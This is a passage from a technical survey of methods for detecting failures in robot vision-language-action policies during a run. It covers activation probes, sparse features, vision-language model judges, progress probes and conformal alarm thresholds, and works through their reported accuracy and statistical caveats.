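The third step is necessary because OpenVLA failed in 46% of 1,400 rollouts under changed conditions. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% when objects were in different places to 77.5% when the camera had moved.

Zhu and colleagues held out one task at a time. After 60 of at most 220 actions, the failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.813 for ActProbe and 0.806 for SAFE-MLP. Removing the activations lowered its AUROC to 0.791, and removing the action statistics lowered it to 0.834, so both inputs improve the prediction. Holding out tasks was a fairly mild test, because all ten tasks involve putting a black bowl on a plate and the training data covered all seven kinds of change.

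The system would need more work before it could be used as an alarm. It gives no failure score to rollouts that the first classifier labels familiar, and 45 of the 649 failures went unscored for this reason. Its score also fluctuates. At action 60, 13% of the successful runs were above the threshold of 0.5, but 51% had crossed it at least once by then.

### Sparse and interpretable features

A single coordinate of an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning, so it is hard to tell why a detector that reads the whole vector has raised an alarm. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the vector x as a sum of directions u_i from a large learned set:

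x ≈ b + α_1 u_1 + α_2 u_2 + … + α_m u_m

Here b is a constant vector, and training keeps almost all the weights α_i at zero. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers can study when it becomes active.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, found that such features predict the outcome of OpenVLA rollouts about as well as the original activations, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80. They also checked whether the warnings came in time by letting the policy try four more times from saved simulator states in failed runs. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which the policy no longer succeeded.

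| Alarm threshold | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Before the point of no return, the sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71. This may largely reflect how hard each task is, since the test rollouts came from the same ten tasks as the training rollouts and OpenVLA's success rate on them ranged from 12% to 80%. Ranking all 500 rollouts only by their task's failure rate would give an AUROC of about 0.70. A test on unseen tasks would rule out this shortcut, but Rogers and colleagues did not run one.

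*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) gives features names such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next". Its detector, MIND, computes a score as a weighted sum of how often each named feature has been active recently and how often it has switched on or off, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per name. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, MIND can report that the policy was about to close the gripper too early.

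On four simulated tasks with π0.5, a detector using the named features had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A detector using the full activations had an AUROC of 0.988 and raised false alarms in 6%. This test used new starting positions for known tasks, while the OpenVLA tests also included an unseen task in each of three task sets. Explanation was much less reliable than detection. A language model diagnosing failures from MIND's record correctly identified the type of 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

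### Learning from the moments before a mistake

Podolinsky and colleagues argue that training on activations from after a mistake misleads a failure detector. For their detector, VLA-TuG, a vision-language model processes the video of each failed rollout and marks when the mistake becomes apparent or when a person would take over. They label all steps up to that time as failure and exclude the later steps from training. An LSTM then learns to predict failure from activations in the vision-language part of the policy.

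The main test measured early detection on LIBERO-X, a large set of simulated tasks. It used three kinds of unseen task: new tasks, new combinations of familiar skills and objects, and tasks that need a new skill. For every false alarm rate up to 40%, Podolinsky and colleagues measured the share of failures that a detector flagged by the marked time, then averaged these shares. A detector that flagged failures early at the same rate as it raised false alarms would score 0.20.

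| Detector | New task | New combination | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| STAC | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Mahalanobis distance, with failed runs | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| FailureSpot | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| ActProbe | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

VLA-TuG has a clear lead only when the skill is new. In the new-skill test, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.71 on seen tasks, more than any other detector, but only 0.16 on unseen ones. This is the strongest evidence for the concern that detectors merely memorise failures.

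ActProbe scored low, although it did well in its own paper. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because it also scored 0.20 or lower on the seen tasks of LIBERO-X. Its signals may appear only after the robot has started to go wrong, which is too late to score well on this measure.

VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten kinds of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp or a failed placement. On unseen tasks, its accuracy, averaged over the kinds of failure, was up to 79% higher than a baseline that always predicts the most common kind. If all ten kinds occur in a test, this baseline scores 10%, so VLA-TuG's accuracy is at most about 18%. The correct kind was more often among its top three predictions, but a robot could not safely choose its recovery from the top prediction alone.

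VLA-TuG can bound missed failures as well as false alarms because its calibration set includes failures. It uses a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test to look for thresholds that meet its targets for both with 90% confidence. It found no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs, depending on the targets, and returned none. In the runs that did return a threshold, both targets always held on seen tasks, but on unseen tasks the false alarm target held in only 40% to 86% of them.

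With both bounds, an operator can also work out how trustworthy an alarm is. If a share p of runs fail, the detector flags at least a share β of them in time and false alarms occur in at most a share α of successful runs, then

probability that an alarm is correct ≥ pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

For example, with β = 0.6 and α = 0.2, at least 56% of alarms are correct if 30% of runs fail. If only 10% of runs fail, the guarantee drops to 25%.

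## Judging task progress with vision-language models and progress probes

When a robot stalls or puts an object in the wrong place, its plans may stay consistent and its embeddings may look ordinary. To detect such a failure, a monitor needs information about the task and how far along the robot should be. A vision-language model (VLM) has learned a lot about everyday tasks, so it can judge a run from the camera images and a written task description, without examples of failure. Another method, which takes less computation, is to estimate the share of the task still to do and compare it with the time elapsed.

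### How a vision-language model monitors a run

Agia and colleagues paired STAC, their check on successive plans, with a VLM in a system called Sentinel. STAC is responsible for erratic failures and the VLM for task progression failures. The VLM needs no training or calibration. At each query, it receives:

- a description of the task, including what counts as finished
- the camera images from the start of the run until now, about one per second
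- the elapsed time and the time limit.

The prompt asks the VLM to reason in four steps:

1. Write questions whose answers would describe how the robot and the objects have moved.
2. Answer them in visual detail.
3. Use the answers and the elapsed time to decide whether the robot can still finish.
4. Conclude with "ok" or "failure".

A verdict of "failure" raises the alarm, so the method needs no score or threshold. The VLM needs the two times because a half-closed box looks the same whether the robot is slow or stuck. A half-closed box is normal with 16 seconds left, but with 2 seconds left the robot will almost certainly not finish. The prompt also instructs the VLM to answer "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time. Agia and colleagues found that the VLM described the video more accurately when it wrote its own questions than when they supplied the questions.

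They queried the VLM only twice per run. Queries were slow and expensive, and a robot that has stalled rarely needs an instant response.

### Sentinel's results with 2024 models

When GPT-4o was given only the latest image, it flagged every run of the box-closing task as a failure, including the successful ones. Without the earlier images, it could not determine where the lids were or whether the arms had closed them, so it output "failure" once the time was up. With the full video, it detected 77% of failures and raised no alarm in 91% of successful runs.

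Most failures in that test were erratic. The table compares that test with the cloth task (Cover Object), where nearly all failures were task progression failures. All three models received video.

| Model | Close Box: true positive rate | Close Box: true negative rate | Cover Object: true positive rate | Cover Object: true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
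| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o was the best model on the box task but flagged nearly every run on the cloth task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best on the cloth task but did worse than guessing on the box task. Claude also did fairly well on the cloth task with a single image, with rates of 0.71 and 0.82, perhaps because one image is enough to show whether a cloth covers an object.

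Agia and colleagues improved the cloth results by querying Claude with three prompts and taking a majority vote. The first was the standard prompt, the second added a video of a successful run, and the third added images of the finished task, also from successful runs. The vote caught 85% of failures with a true negative rate of 0.93.

The VLM was most useful for failures that STAC misses. In tests on both tasks where most failures were task progression failures, STAC alone caught 44% of the failures. Adding the VLM raised this to 93%, and raised the false alarm rate on successful runs by 7 percentage points. This result uses the better VLM for each task, GPT-4o for the box and Claude for the cloth. A team without labelled failures would not have known which to choose, and the wrong choice on the cloth task would have stopped almost every successful run.

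The alarms also usually came when the run was nearly over. On the box task, GPT-4o's first alarm came an average of 21 seconds into a 24-second run. On the cloth task, Claude's came 12 seconds into a 13-second run.

### Newer models on completed attempts

These models are now several generations old. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and some newer ones, on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used physical robots. About three quarters of the attempts come from sources where the failures were unstaged and happened during ordinary policy runs or remote control. Each model received the instruction and a recording of the whole attempt, and judged whether the robot had succeeded.

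Judging a recording of a completed attempt is easier than monitoring a run in progress, because the recording usually shows the outcome. A runtime monitor has to predict the outcome from an unfinished run and tell slow progress from no progress. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the same models would do during a run.

Even so, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, had an average balanced accuracy of only 0.77. Gemma-4-31B, whose weights are public, scored 0.75 and GPT-4o 0.69. Scores varied widely between sources. On RoboFAC's recordings of badly placed or badly gripped objects, Gemini scored 0.90 and Gemma 0.95. On REASSEMBLE, in which a person steers an arm to assemble small parts, Gemini scored 0.60, Gemma 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.54.

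Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the models do well when success depends on which object moved and poorly when it depends on physical contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated or a gripper has closed on a part. The REASSEMBLE scores fit this explanation, but REASSEMBLE is only one source, with 124 attempts, and the researchers did not label the other attempts by whether success depended on contact. They describe the distinction as their interpretation of the examples they inspected, not a measurement.

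Part of the problem may be that the decisive detail fills only a small part of the image. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini draw a box around the region that would show the outcome, then gave it recordings cropped to that box. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 answers but made 160 correct ones wrong, so it also removed useful context in many cases. On REASSEMBLE, the score rose only from 0.57 to 0.59.

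### Training a model to judge success

On FailBench, each of the five detectors trained specifically on robot failures scored below the general model it was built from.

| Specialist | Specialist's balanced accuracy | Original model's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

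The differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to matter. But Guardian's average includes two sources from its own developers, on which it did better than the original model. On the other eleven sources, Guardian scored 0.596 and the original model scored 0.639.

RoboFAC-7B shows how a weak detector can score well on an unbalanced test set. Its reported accuracy was 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

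RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B are both clearly biased towards "failure". Navasardyan and colleagues report that the general models have the opposite bias and tend to answer "success" when the evidence is unclear. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, yet Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. In another, some grapes appear to be in the gripper from one camera angle, and Gemma answers "success" even though two other views show the grapes on the table.

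The evidence for this bias is weak. It comes from an informal inspection of a small share of the errors, mostly Gemma's, and Navasardyan and colleagues say it has no statistical support. The general models in Sentinel's tests mostly made the opposite mistake and flagged successful runs as failures, although they worked with simulated images and a prompt that stressed the time limit. A team therefore needs to check which mistake a VLM will tend to make with its own camera, task and prompt.

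More reasoning is unlikely to help, since Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for correct ones.

Specialist training can work well when the detector stays with the robot it was trained on. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a 27-billion-parameter VLM on 52,598 labelled attempts. It receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. Instead of writing out its reasoning, it produces one score for the word "true" and one for "false", and a formula turns them into a probability:

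P(success) = exp(score of "true") / [exp(score of "true") + exp(score of "false")]

A small correction, fitted on separate data, first adjusts the two scores. Chen compared RoboJev with the same model before robot training. Some of the training data came from the SO-101, a low-cost arm.

| Test set | Attempts | RoboJev's balanced accuracy | Original model's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, held-out runs | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% |
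| SO-101, only the two tasks absent from training | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% |
| Other labs and robots | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% |

Training helped on the familiar arm and mostly on familiar tasks. It brought no gain on other labs and robots, which matches the pattern on FailBench. RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable there, with the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy growing from about 3 to 15 percentage points. The scores may be slightly too high because Chen had looked at the test sets while developing the model.

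General models from 2026 do much better than those in the FailBench comparison, at least on the SO-101. GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the 268 runs using only four frames from each, and 96.3% on the two tasks that RoboJev had not seen. Both studies took their SO-101 runs from the ArmnetBench collection, on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78. However, FailBench used only runs of π0.5, the most successful policy in the collection, while Chen's runs came from seven policies, and weaker policies may fail in more obvious ways.

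RoboJev would need changes before it could serve as an alarm during a run. It is trained to treat an unfinished attempt as a failure, and some of its negative examples are successful runs that Chen cut short, so it is likely to give a low probability of success to any healthy run that is only half done. It is better suited to deciding, at the end of an attempt, whether the robot should try again.

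### Comparing progress with the clock

A monitor that works during the run needs an estimate that changes steadily as the task advances. Progress reward models provide such an estimate. Developers build them mainly for reinforcement learning, where the estimate can serve as the reward that a policy is trained to increase. Robometer, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, was trained on videos of successful, failed and partly completed robot attempts. It outputs both the progress so far and the probability that the robot has completed the task.

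*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) turns Robometer's progress estimates into an alarm. It combines the estimates from successful runs into a curve of normal progress for each task. The score for a new run is how far its estimated progress lags behind this curve, and the alarm sounds when the lag exceeds a threshold. Because the curve comes from Robometer's own estimates, a constant error, such as always reading 10 points too low on some task, cancels out.

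Their own method, the progress probe, replaces the large VLM with a linear formula that reads the policy's internal activations. They tested it on π0.5, and it works like this:

1. They run the policy's network on successful demonstrations and record the activations z from one layer of its vision-language part, averaged over all tokens.
2. They label each moment t of a demonstration of length T with the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T. No person has to label anything.
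3. Linear regression finds the weights w and constant b for which w·z + b comes closest to these labels.
4. At run time, the monitor compares the estimate with the share that should remain at time t, given the average length μ of a successful run.

score = (w·z + b) − (1 − t/μ)

The score is positive when the robot is behind schedule and negative when it is ahead. Only a positive score above the threshold raises an alarm, so a robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers one.

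In an invented example, successful runs take 20 seconds on average and the threshold is 0.25. The robot works on schedule for 4 seconds and then stalls, so the probe's estimate stays at 0.8.

| Time | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that should remain | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probe's estimate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The score passes 0.25 at 9 seconds, five seconds after the stall began. For a robot that was on schedule, the delay is the threshold times μ, here 0.25 × 20 = 5 seconds. If the robot had slowed to half speed instead, the score would have grown half as fast and the alarm would have come ten seconds after the slowdown. A threshold high enough to allow for ordinary differences in speed therefore makes the monitor slow to detect a stall, especially on long tasks.

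### How well progress probes work

Bhardwaj and colleagues fitted the probe on 300 successful demonstrations of six simulated tasks and tested it on 600 policy runs, half of them failures. They measured AUROC for whole runs using the highest score in each run. They also measured it for single moments using hand-labeled failure times. They repeated the tests with three of the six tasks left out of training. The last two columns show the share of failures caught by the halfway point and by the end of the run, at a threshold that gives 5% false alarms.

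| Monitor | Trained on failed runs | AUROC, whole runs | AUROC, moments | AUROC, whole runs of unseen tasks | Caught by halfway | Caught by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | no | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 | 19% | 64% |
| Robometer, as released | yes, on other data | 0.779 | 0.666 | – | 8% | 33% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | yes | 0.922 | 0.830 | – | 34% | 72% |
| SAFE-MLP | yes | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 | 8% | 77% |
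| SAFE-LSTM | yes | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 | 37% | 72% |
| logpZO | no | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 | – | – |

On whole runs, the probe does almost as well as detectors that need failed runs, though it needs none itself. Its main advantage over logpZO, a novelty score that also needs no failed runs, is on unseen tasks, where logpZO drops to 0.634. A new task looks unfamiliar even when it is going well, but the signs that a task is nearly done may be similar across tasks. The probe is weaker at identifying the moment of failure, probably because a robot takes time to fall behind schedule.

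Robometer's other output, the probability of success, was close to chance as an alarm, with an AUROC of 0.51 before fine-tuning and 0.505 after. This output is mainly meant for the end of a run. The progress output worked much better, but each estimate took about half a second. The probe took 0.026 milliseconds because the policy has already computed the activations it uses.

Some of the probe's success may come from its use of elapsed time. When a run lasts longer than average, the share that should remain becomes negative, and the score rises even if the probe's estimate is zero. If failed runs last until the time limit while successful ones stop early, a timer alone would separate many of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report a timer as a baseline, but another of their tests suggests that the activations matter too. They fitted the same kind of probe to different networks, keeping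 elapsed time in the formula. The AUROC was 0.93 with activations from π0.5 (slightly above the 0.909 in the main comparison), 0.88 with those from PaliGemma, the VLM on which π0.5 is based, and 0.61 with those from Robometer before fine-tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that learning to predict actions gives a network a better representation of progress than learning from images and text alone.

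Using a fixed average length is also a weakness. A task that takes longer than the demonstrations used to compute μ will look late from the start. A probe can also make the same error as the policy. If the gripper misses an object and the policy continues as though the grasp had succeeded, the activations may keep advancing as in a normal run.

Tests on a physical arm gave mixed results. They covered six tasks, each with ten successful and ten failed runs. The figures are AUROCs for single moments.

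| Task | Progress probe | Robometer, fine-tuned | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Putting a knife in a bowl | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Taking one of two stacked spoons | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Moving an open bag of candy | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Moving an open bag of coffee | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Pouring coffee beans | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Bhardwaj and colleagues report the highest average for the probe, 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO. However, averaging the scores in the table gives 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for logpZO, which puts logpZO ahead of the probe. The probe did have a clear lead on tasks left out of its training, 0.81 to 0.69.

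Pouring was the probe's worst task. Spilled beans cover only a small part of the image, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that they barely change the activations. A spill also need not slow the robot down, so a monitor that looks for delay may miss it. Yet the probe scored 0.84 on pouring when it was fitted without any pouring demonstrations. With only 20 runs per task, this difference is a reason not to rely on any single task's score.

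### Predicting the effect of the next actions

Both Robometer and the probe notice a problem only after progress has slowed. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, try to raise the alarm earlier by predicting what the proposed actions will lead to. Their monitor estimates the risk of failure, not progress, and needs failed runs for training. It has two parts:

1. The detector compresses the current camera images into a vector z and turns z into a risk between 0 and 1. In training, the target is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one.
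2. The predictor takes z and the next actions in the policy's chunk, and predicts what z will be after the robot has executed them. The detector's final layer then turns this predicted vector into a future risk.

An alarm sounds when either risk exceeds its threshold, which is set from held-out successful runs and can vary over the run. The rising target lets the detector recognise a stall. If robots in the training data got stuck with the gripper beside a cup, the same image appears many times late in failed runs with targets close to 1, so the detector learns to give it a high risk. A robot that stalls in a position that no failed training run reached may go unnoticed, because the detector takes only the current images as input and does not track how long the robot has been there.

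Liu and colleagues rank monitors mainly by a time-weighted accuracy, which is like balanced accuracy except that it weights each detected failure by the fraction of the run remaining at the first alarm. The table compares ReAP with the best competing monitor on this measure. It also compares ReAP with FIPER, which needs no failed runs, on ordinary balanced accuracy. RoboTwin is a set of simulated two-arm tasks, and Fast-WAM is another policy.

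| Policy and benchmark | Time-weighted: ReAP | Time-weighted: best competitor | Balanced accuracy: ReAP | Balanced accuracy: FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.701 | 0.622 (SAFE-MLP) | 0.770 | 0.808 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.780 | 0.758 (SAFE-MLP) | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.701 | 0.667 (RND) | 0.785 | 0.815 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.651 | 0.578 (SAFE-LSTM) | 0.779 | 0.597 |

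ReAP's advantage is mostly speed. With OpenVLA, it raised its first alarm on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 81% for FIPER, counting missed failures as 100%. When alarm time is ignored, FIPER does about as well as ReAP or better with three of the four policies.

Looking ahead improves the result only modestly. With OpenVLA, time-weighted accuracy was 0.671 for the detector alone, 0.683 for the predictor alone, and 0.701 for the two together. The predictor uses the actions, since its score fell to 0.618 when Liu and colleagues gave it actions from a different run of the same task, but the current images already contain most of the information about risk.

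On a physical robot running π0.5, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. SAFE-MLP scored 0.69, 0.89 and 0.68 on the same recorded runs. When the score also took alarm time into account, SAFE-MLP was slightly ahead on cloth folding, with 0.624 to ReAP's 0.603.

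## Setting the alarm threshold and combining detectors

A failure score triggers an alarm only when it passes a threshold chosen in advance. A team with no failed runs can set the threshold near the top of the range of scores from successful runs, because it can't search for the value that best separates failures from successes. Conformal prediction is one way to do this, and it also bounds the rate of false alarms.

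### A constant threshold

The simplest version works like this:

1. Run the policy under normal conditions until it has completed M successful rollouts.
2. Compute the failure score at every decision and keep only the highest score from each rollout.
3. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate δ, such as 0.05.
4. Sort the M highest scores in ascending order. The threshold is the k-th of them, where k is (M + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up.
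5. At run time, raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

A run with 50 decisions gives the monitor 50 chances to raise a false alarm. Using each run's highest score accounts for this, because a successful run triggers a false alarm only if its highest score is above the threshold. STAC's score is a running total, so its highest score is the final one.

The bound assumes that a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that the M + 1 runs could have come in any order with equal probability. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this. If we rank all M + 1 highest scores, the new run is then equally likely to take any position. It causes a false alarm only if it lands above the k-th calibration score, which leaves M + 1 − k positions. Ignoring ties,

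probability of a false alarm = (M + 1 − k) / (M + 1) ≤ δ,

because k is at least (M + 1)(1 − δ). The argument works for any score, however it is distributed.

With 50 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, (M + 1)(1 − δ) is 48.45, which rounds up to k = 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The probability of a false alarm is then 2/51, or 3.9%.

### How many runs a 5% bound needs

The formula has no solution when k is larger than M. Even if the threshold is the highest calibration score, the new run has a probability of 1/(M + 1) of exceeding it, so no finite threshold can give a smaller bound.

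| Successful calibration runs | Smallest false alarm rate the method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1/11 ≈ 9.1% |
| 19 | 1/20 = 5% |
| 50 | 1/51 ≈ 2.0% |
| 99 | 1/100 = 1% |

A 5% bound therefore needs at least 19 successful runs. For the chair task on a physical robot, Agia and colleagues calibrated STAC on 10 runs and describe the threshold as the 95th percentile. The proof in their appendix uses a corrected quantile, (M + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up and divided by M. For 10 runs this is 11/10, which would require an 11th score, so the formula gives an infinite threshold and the monitor would never raise an alarm. STAC did raise alarms in that test, so the threshold was presumably an ordinary 95th percentile, which the 5% bound does not cover. If the software used the highest of the ten scores, the bound is 9.1%. If it interpolated between the two highest, as many programs do, the bound can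 be as weak as 2/11, or 18%.

Other work also leaves out the correction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the uncorrected 0.9 quantile of the highest scores. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures from a graph of the objects in the scene, also uses an uncorrected quantile but notes that this makes its false alarm rate approximate. Omitting the correction makes little difference with hundreds of runs, though the effect is large with only ten.

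As Agia and colleagues point out, the bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a team with one set may get a false alarm rate above it. Suppose the team uses 19 runs and takes the highest score as its threshold. Its true false alarm rate exceeds 10% if all 19 scores come from the lower 90% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. With 99 runs and the threshold at the 95th-lowest score, the average rate is still 5%, but the probability of a true rate above 10% drops to about 2.5%.

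### Thresholds that change during the run

Many scores rise and fall as a task moves from one stage to the next. A constant threshold has to allow for the highest normal peak, so it is too lenient everywhere else. For this reason, Park and colleagues use a conformal band, a threshold that follows the normal course of the score. Ma and colleagues also use one.

Xu and colleagues and Römer and colleagues build the band by splitting the successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ(t) at each time step. For every run i in the second group, they compute its largest deviation from this average,

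R_i = the maximum over t of (score_i(t) − μ(t)) / s(t),

and take a high quantile q of these deviations. The threshold is then

threshold(t) = μ(t) + q · s(t).

The function s(t) sets the shape of the band. If it is constant, the band has the same width throughout. It can also be larger at times when successful runs vary more. Each run again contributes a single number, R_i, so the ranking argument works as before and the bound covers the whole run. (As printed, the formula in Xu and colleagues' appendix subtracts the score from the average, which would measure dips instead of peaks. Römer and colleagues use the absolute difference, which counts both and can make the band wider than necessary.)

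In a hypothetical example, successful runs score 2 while the robot reaches for an object, 8 while grasping it and 2 while carrying it. The band is 1.5 wide, and the constant threshold is just above the normal peak.

| Stage | Average score in successful runs | Constant threshold | Band | Score when the robot drops the object while carrying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, 0–5 s | 2 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
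| Grasping, 5–8 s | 8 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Carrying, 8–15 s | 2 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

Only the band catches the dropped object. But it also raises a false alarm on a successful run if the robot misses its first grasp and succeeds on a second attempt at 9 seconds, when the score is 8 and the band allows 3.5.

Römer and colleagues note this weakness and recommend a constant threshold when a task can unfold on several different schedules. A band also needs enough calibration scores at every time step. Failed runs often last longer than successful ones, so there may be few or no successful runs to compare with the late part of a failed run, and developers have to pad the shorter runs. Seligmann and colleagues rejected the band and use constant thresholds throughout because episodes in their drawer task vary greatly in length.

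When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a band, the average alarm came earlier in all eight of their simulated settings. On Square, where a successful run takes about 151 steps, the average alarm under familiar conditions moved from step 352 to step 119. Weighted accuracy improved in five of the eight settings, but on Can with the camera bump it fell from 0.26 to 0.05.

Splitting the runs leaves fewer for calibration, since only the second group counts towards the 19 runs needed for a 5% bound. On physical robots, Xu and colleagues aimed for 5% with between 12 and 23 runs in the second group, so only their largest sets were large enough. They also found that changing δ between 0.01 and 0.10 had little effect on physical tasks, because with so few runs several values of δ give the same threshold.

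Römer and colleagues also tested a simpler threshold, which they call time-varying. It is set separately at each time step so that about a share δ of successful runs should score above it. This makes it much more sensitive than a band. If a run had 20 independent decisions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successful runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) would trigger at least one. Real scores are correlated from one decision to the next, so the rate is lower, but it can still exceed 5% for the whole run. Zheng and colleagues had the same problem when they let 5% of individual TIDE scores lie above the threshold.

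### What the bound leaves out

The false alarm bound does not limit missed failures. A monitor that gave each run a random score would satisfy a 5% bound but catch only about 5% of failures, and successful runs alone can't be used to check whether a monitor does better than that. A bound on missed failures requires calibration on failed runs, as in Podolinsky and colleagues' detector.

The bound is also no longer guaranteed when conditions change, because new runs are then not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Agia and colleagues state that their bound does not cover successes in unfamiliar conditions. Ma and colleagues calibrate on successful runs of tasks the detector has already seen, so their bound does not cover new tasks either. Recalibrating in each new setting restores the bound, but requires successful runs from that setting.

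Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, combines novelty (RND-OE) with action entropy (ACE). They averaged their results over values of δ from 0.01 to 0.10, so by the theorem, false alarms should have occurred in at most about 5.5% of successful runs. The actual rate was 13% with constant thresholds and 16% with bands. They explain that the bound holds only under familiar conditions, and many of their test runs had altered conditions.

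FIPER breaks another condition of its own theorem because Römer and colleagues trained RND-OE on the calibration runs. They say this worked well in their experiments. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which trains a network to predict a VLA's chance of success, avoids this problem by setting successful runs aside before training. Setting runs aside is harder with only 10 runs from a physical robot. If five are used for training, the lowest false alarm rate the other five can guarantee is 1/6, or about 17%.

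### Adding up scores over time

A monitor can compare the threshold with the latest score alone, with the sum over a sliding window of recent decisions, or with the running total since the start. All three are versions of the same formula,

total at decision n = s_n + s_(n−1) + … + s_(n−w+1),

where w is the window length. With w = 1 only the latest score counts, and if w is longer than the run, the result is the running total.

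The choice between thresholding the latest score, the sum over a recent window or the running total determines which failures a monitor can catch. Suppose that successful runs last 20 decisions and score 1 at each, except for a single spike of 4. The highest value in a successful run is then 4 for the latest score, 8 for the sum over a window of five decisions and 23 for the running total. We set the thresholds at these values, and anything higher triggers an alarm.

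| Run | Latest score | Window of 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails: the score rises to 3 at decision 11 and stays there | no alarm | alarm at decision 12 | alarm at decision 15 |
| Fails: the robot stalls, but the score stays at 1 until the time limit | no alarm | no alarm | alarm at decision 24 |
| Succeeds slowly: one early spike, 26 decisions in total | no alarm | no alarm | false alarm at decision 21 |

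The window detects a moderate but lasting rise fastest. Only the running total catches the stalled robot, but it does this by acting as a timer, so it also flags the slow success. A timer is useful if every healthy run takes about the same time.

The ablations by Römer and colleagues are consistent with this. With constant thresholds, running totals could improve accuracy but detected failures much later than windows did. With the sensitive per-step threshold, using only the latest score caused false alarms in most successful runs. Seligmann and colleagues apply a moving average to ACC, which acts like a window except that old scores lose weight gradually. They found that LLMD, their novelty score, needed no smoothing.

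There is no standard window length. In the main comparison by Römer and colleagues, the best window ranged from 1 decision for RND-OE alone to 45 for ACE. FIPER used windows of 25 and 50 decisions for its two scores, so it effectively used running totals on the short chair task.

These were also the best values in hindsight, because Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that gave each method the highest time-weighted accuracy across the test tasks. Calculating that accuracy requires failed runs, so a team with only successful runs could calibrate the threshold in the same way but would have to guess the window length and threshold type.

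### Requiring both detectors or either one

A monitor with two detectors can raise an alarm when both exceed their thresholds (AND) or when either does (OR). FIPER uses AND. Sentinel, which pairs STAC with a vision-language model, uses OR, and so does VLA-FAIL, which pairs ACC with LLMD.

Suppose each of two detectors raises a false alarm in at most a fraction δ of successful runs. If the alarm requires both detectors to fire (AND), the combined rate is still at most δ, because every combined false alarm is also a false alarm of the first detector. If either detector can trigger the alarm (OR), the combined rate can reach 2δ when the detectors flag different runs. To keep the OR rate within 5%, a team can set each detector to 2.5%, which needs 39 calibration runs instead of 19.

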